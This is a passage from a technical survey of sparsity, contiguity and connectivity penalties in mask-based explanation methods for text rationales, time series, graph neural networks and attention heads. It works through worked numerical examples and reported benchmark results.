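Lei and colleagues trained their explainer with REINFORCE. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the 0/1 gates with a relative of the hard concrete distribution called HardKuma. It stretches and clips a Kumaraswamy distribution, which falls below k with probability 1 − (1 − k^a)^b. When the stretched interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a gate is exactly zero with probability

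1 − (1 − (1/12)^a)^b

With a = b = 0.5, the gate is 0 in 16% of draws, 1 in 21% and between them in the rest.

Both penalties now have exact expected values that gradient descent can minimise. If word t has a nonzero gate with probability p_t, the expected count is the sum of these probabilities. For two neighbouring words with independent gates and keep probabilities p and q, a switch occurs when the text keeps one word and drops the other, which has probability

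p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose the keep probabilities for "The film was really good" are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The expected count is 2.1. The four pairs of neighbours switch with probabilities 0.26, 0.26, 0.74 and 0.26, so the expected number of switches is 1.52. The next table compares this mask with two others that have the same expected count.

| Keep probabilities | Expected count | Expected switches | TV of the probabilities |
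|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.52 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.64 | 2.4 |
| 0.42 for every word | 2.1 | 1.95 | 0 |

The last row shows how expected switches differ from the total variation of a soft mask. A uniform soft mask has no total variation, but random gates with the same probabilities still switch often. For p ≥ q, the switch probability is (p − q) + 2q(1 − p). The first term is ordinary total variation, and the second is zero only if q is 0 or p is 1. The coherence term therefore also pushes gate probabilities towards 0 or 1.

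The formula assumes that the gates are independent. But in the beer experiment each gate depends on the gates before it, so Bastings and colleagues estimate the penalties using sampled sequences. They also replace the fixed λ1 with a multiplier that moves the selected share of the text towards a target.

Both papers measure precision, the share of selected words that lie in sentences human annotators labeled as being about the right aspect of the beer. All methods in the table select 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for smell and palate.

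| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues' copy of that method | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These results provide little evidence about the effect of the coherence term. A word in a relevant sentence counts the same whether it stands alone or in a phrase, and neither paper reports a beer experiment without the coherence term. HardKuma's coherence weight was between 0.0001 and 0.0004, compared with 0.0004 to 0.0008 for the copy of Lei and colleagues' method, so stronger smoothing does not explain HardKuma's advantage. Lei and colleagues tried a coherence weight of zero on a second task, finding similar questions on a technical forum,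 but did not report its results separately.

### Phrases by rule or by preference

A method can also require the selected words to be consecutive, rather than only encouraging it. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) uses importance scores to select either the k highest-scoring words or the span of k consecutive words with the highest total score. If five words score 5, 1, 1, 4 and 3 and k is 2, the unrestricted method selects the words scoring 5 and 4. The span method selects the words scoring 4 and 3, which leaves out the most important word.

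Size limits work the same way for text as for pictures. *CREST* (2023) builds on an extractor called SPECTRA, which keeps at most a share B of the words, rounded up, so B = 30% allows four words out of twelve. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), rationale extractors combine sparsity and contiguity penalties whether they use random gates or a deterministic relaxation.

Sparsity and coherence penalties are still used together. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes a term that pulls the share of selected text towards a preset level and another that favours coherent selections. According to the paper, both are meant to make the selections readable to humans. This is a reason to prefer phrases, but it is not evidence that the predictor relies on phrases.

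A predictor trained on the rationale never receives the dropped words, so a coherent selection at least shows which words it could use, though it may ignore some of them. An existing model, by contrast, learned from whole texts, and a coherence term cannot change which words it uses. DiffMask, which De Cao and colleagues built for such models, has no term that penalizes switches between kept and dropped words.

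### Jumps over time

A multivariate time series has one axis with an order and one without. Hour 12 comes between hours 11 and 13, but heart rate has no natural place between glucose and temperature. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, therefore smooth along time only. Their method, Dynamask, gives every feature i at every time t a mask value and minimises

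prediction term + λa·(sorted area loss) + λc·(sum of |m(t+1, i) − m(t, i)|)

The hospital data has 31 features over 48 hours. Keeping a patient's heart rate for the last nine hours adds one jump, because the end of the record does not count as a jump. Keeping nine different measurements at hour 30 adds 18 jumps, two for each measurement. The penalty therefore suits a slow change in one feature better than a sudden event that shows in many features at once.

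Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the jump term as an optional way to express a prior belief or a user's preference. They set its weight to zero in three of their four experiments, including one where the correct mask contains five features over 25 consecutive steps and smoothing should have helped most.

The weight was 1 only in the state experiment, where a hidden state determines at each of 200 steps whether the label depends on the second or the third feature. With the paper's transition probabilities, the third feature matters at about 90% of steps, and the next state does not depend on the current one. The steps where the second feature matters are therefore mostly isolated, and a jump penalty discourages masks that follow them.

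The same numbers show that a mask can score well on this benchmark without tracking changes over time. A mask that keeps the third feature throughout has no jumps, yet its precision and recall would both be about 0.90, compared with Dynamask's threshold-averaged scores of 0.88 and 0.70. Without a run at λc = 0, there is also no way to tell what the jump term contributed.

### Learned fills without a smoothness term

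The value that replaces a masked one also depends on which times count as close. Dynamask uses a blur or average of nearby times. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a series with regular spikes. Even if one spike is unimportant, replacing it with a local average flattens it and changes the input sharply. A better replacement would be another spike, one full period away.

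Enguehard therefore trains a network to produce the fill r(x) together with the mask:

prediction term + λ1·‖m‖₁ + λ2·‖r(x)‖₁

The objective has no area constraint and no jump term. Without the L1 penalty on the fill, the network could copy the input into r(x), and an empty mask would then preserve the prediction perfectly. In a sweep on the state benchmark with λ1 = 1, lowering the fill weight λ2 from 1 to 0.1 raised precision from 0.89 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.75 to 0.08, which would be expected if the fill contained most of the evidence. The results were just as sensitive to the mask weight λ1. With λ2 = 1, precision fell to 0.51 at λ1 = 0.01, and recall fell to 0.16 at λ1 = 10.

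On the hospital data, Enguehard replaced the 20% of values that each method ranked highest with their average over time, then used cross-entropy to measure how much the prediction changed. Higher scores are better, and Dynamask scored 0.097 while the best learned fill scored 0.122. An L1 mask with a fill of zero, which represents the average patient in this data, scored 0.116. Most of the improvement over Dynamask therefore didn't require a learned fill or a smoothness term.

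### Gates and a trend function

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, replace L1 with Gaussian gates and penalise the expected L0 norm. Their method, ContraLSP, also trains the fill to resemble samples from a contrasting group. In place of a jump penalty, it changes the trainable number μ behind each gate to

μ′ = μ·σ(τ(x)·μ)

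where σ is the sigmoid and τ, the trend function, is a small network that sees a feature's whole history. For μ = 1, a trend value of 2 gives μ′ = 0.88 and a value of −2 gives 0.12. Nothing in the formula makes neighbouring gates equal. The mask is smooth over time only if the trend function and the numbers μ are.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the state benchmark and on a second benchmark, Switch-Feature, in which the relevant feature stays the same for 20 steps on average. Mask entropy measures how far the mask values for the truly relevant inputs are from 0 and 1.

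| Method | Precision, Switch-Feature | Recall, Switch-Feature | Entropy (thousands), Switch-Feature | Precision, state | Recall, state | Entropy (thousands), state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.35 | 0.77 | 12.85 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 25.11 |
| Enguehard's method | 0.97 | 0.65 | 6.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 7.54 |
| ContraLSP without trend or contrast | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
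| ContraLSP without trend | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| ContraLSP | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

On the state data, Dynamask's precision is far below the 0.88 originally reported. Enguehard also measured a lower value (0.71) and attributes such differences to errors in the original code.

The trend function raised precision by 0.06 on one benchmark and 0.13 on the other, and hardly changed recall. Doubling the L0 weight from 1 to 2 on the state data also raised precision by 0.13, but it lowered recall from 0.87 to 0.82, so the trend function adds something that a heavier size penalty cannot. Both benchmarks favour smooth masks, however, because the correct answer has long runs in one and is nearly constant in the other. They therefore cannot show whether the trend function would hide brief events. The masks also became softer, and Liu and colleagues did not count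 jumps.

No experiment here changes only the norm from L1 to L0. The closest comparison is between Enguehard's method, which uses L1, and ContraLSP without its two additions, which uses L0. The L0 method had much lower entropy on both benchmarks, which is consistent with the earlier argument that L0 removes the reward for dimming. Its precision was lower on both, and its recall was higher on one and slightly lower on the other. The methods also use different weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about which norm finds the right inputs.

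*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that masking methods now dominate the explanation of time series, and it moves the mask from time alone to a time-frequency representation. This changes which patterns count as compact. A mask that selects five regular spikes has five separate pieces and ten jumps in time, while a few frequencies may describe the whole rhythm.

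### Connected explanations of graphs

*GNNExplainer* combines an L1 penalty on graph links with an entropy term. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) finds that if the prediction term pushes a link's value in the same direction over its whole range, the entropy term only speeds up the value's move to 0 or 1. Both the L1 and entropy terms are computed separately for each link, so neither favours a connected explanation.

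For some tasks, the network's own structure favors connected explanations. Suppose a graph network labels node v, which is linked to node a, and a is linked to node b. Information from b can reach v only through a. If the mask removes the link between v and a, the link between a and b no longer affects the prediction, so the size penalty removes it too. Ying and colleagues therefore expect explanations of node labels to be small connected subgraphs. The final threshold can still disconnect them. If the link between v and a has a value of 0.4 and the link between a and b has a value of 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 removes the first and leaves the second disconnected from v.

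*Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) adds an entropy term over the links that point to the explained node v, so that at least one of them survives. The term does not cover the rest of the path to v. The method then deletes weak links and isolated nodes.

When the network labels a whole graph, it combines information from all nodes, and two distant parts can both affect the label. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the application requires it, as when a chemist expects a single functional group. In molecules that cause mutations, their method highlighted carbon rings as well as NH2 and NO2 groups. If a prediction relied on two separate groups, keeping only the largest piece would remove one of them from the explanation. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*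 (2020) explains predictions on graphs built from tissue images. It masks nodes instead of links and allows the best explanation to be disconnected.

One could extend total variation to graphs by comparing every pair of links that share a node. If the mask keeps k of the d links at a node, k(d − k) of these pairs differ. Keeping one link in the middle of a chain adds 2 to the penalty, while keeping one link between two nodes with 20 links each adds 38. Images don't have this imbalance because a pixel has at most four neighbours. On a graph, the penalty would discourage explanations from including nodes with many links, whether or not the model relies on them.

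*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) adds regularisation terms for a size budget and for connectivity. It varied the connectivity weight from 0 to 10, but only for a single explanation, so the test cannot establish a general benefit. Without regularisation, the method remained competitive on every dataset but one, where the entropy term was important. The explainer is a trained network that scores each link from the vectors of its two end nodes, so links in similar surroundings tend to get similar scores even without a penalty.

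Other methods change what the mask covers. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes GraphMask, which gives each link a separate mask value in every layer of the network, and SubgraphX, which evaluates whole subgraphs. A search that considers only connected subgraphs needs no penalty for disconnected ones, but it cannot return two causes in disconnected parts of the graph.

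The usual tests would not reveal that loss. Ying and colleagues planted small patterns in artificial graphs, such as a five-node "house" or a six-node ring, and checked whether the explanation recovered the pattern that determined a node's label. Each correct answer is a single connected piece, so a connectivity rule can only help. A test of the rule's harm would need labels that depend on two distant patterns.

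### Components without neighbours

Masks over attention heads or neurons use only size terms. Gao and colleagues' circuits control mask size with a penalty, *ConSA* with a target share, and *Matryoshka attribution* with a random budget.

The relabelling test leaves few other options within a layer. Relabelling the heads should not change a smoothness term, so the term must treat every pair of heads alike. Either no two heads are neighbours and the term is zero, or all heads are neighbours and keeping k of n heads gives a total variation of k(n − k), which depends only on how many heads the mask keeps. For a layer of 12 heads, the total variation is 11 for one head kept, 36 for six and 0 for all twelve. Such a term favours keeping or dropping entire layers, but it does not distinguish which heads belong together.

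Layers have an order, and components can also be treated as close if they are connected. In a transformer, however, each head adds its output to a shared set of vectors that all later layers take as input. Almost any selection of heads is therefore connected, so a rule requiring connectivity would exclude very few selections.

Some parts of a network inherit an order from the input. Bastings and colleagues masked individual cells of the attention matrix in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Each cell links a word of the first sentence to a word of the second, so cells in adjacent rows or columns concern adjacent words. Their sparsity term used only the expected number of nonzero cells, with a target of 10%. The trained model kept 8.5% of the cells and reached an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 86.5% for ordinary attention. A coherence term would have been possible,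 but it could penalize correct links, because matching words often come in a different order in the two sentences and the cells that link them are then scattered.
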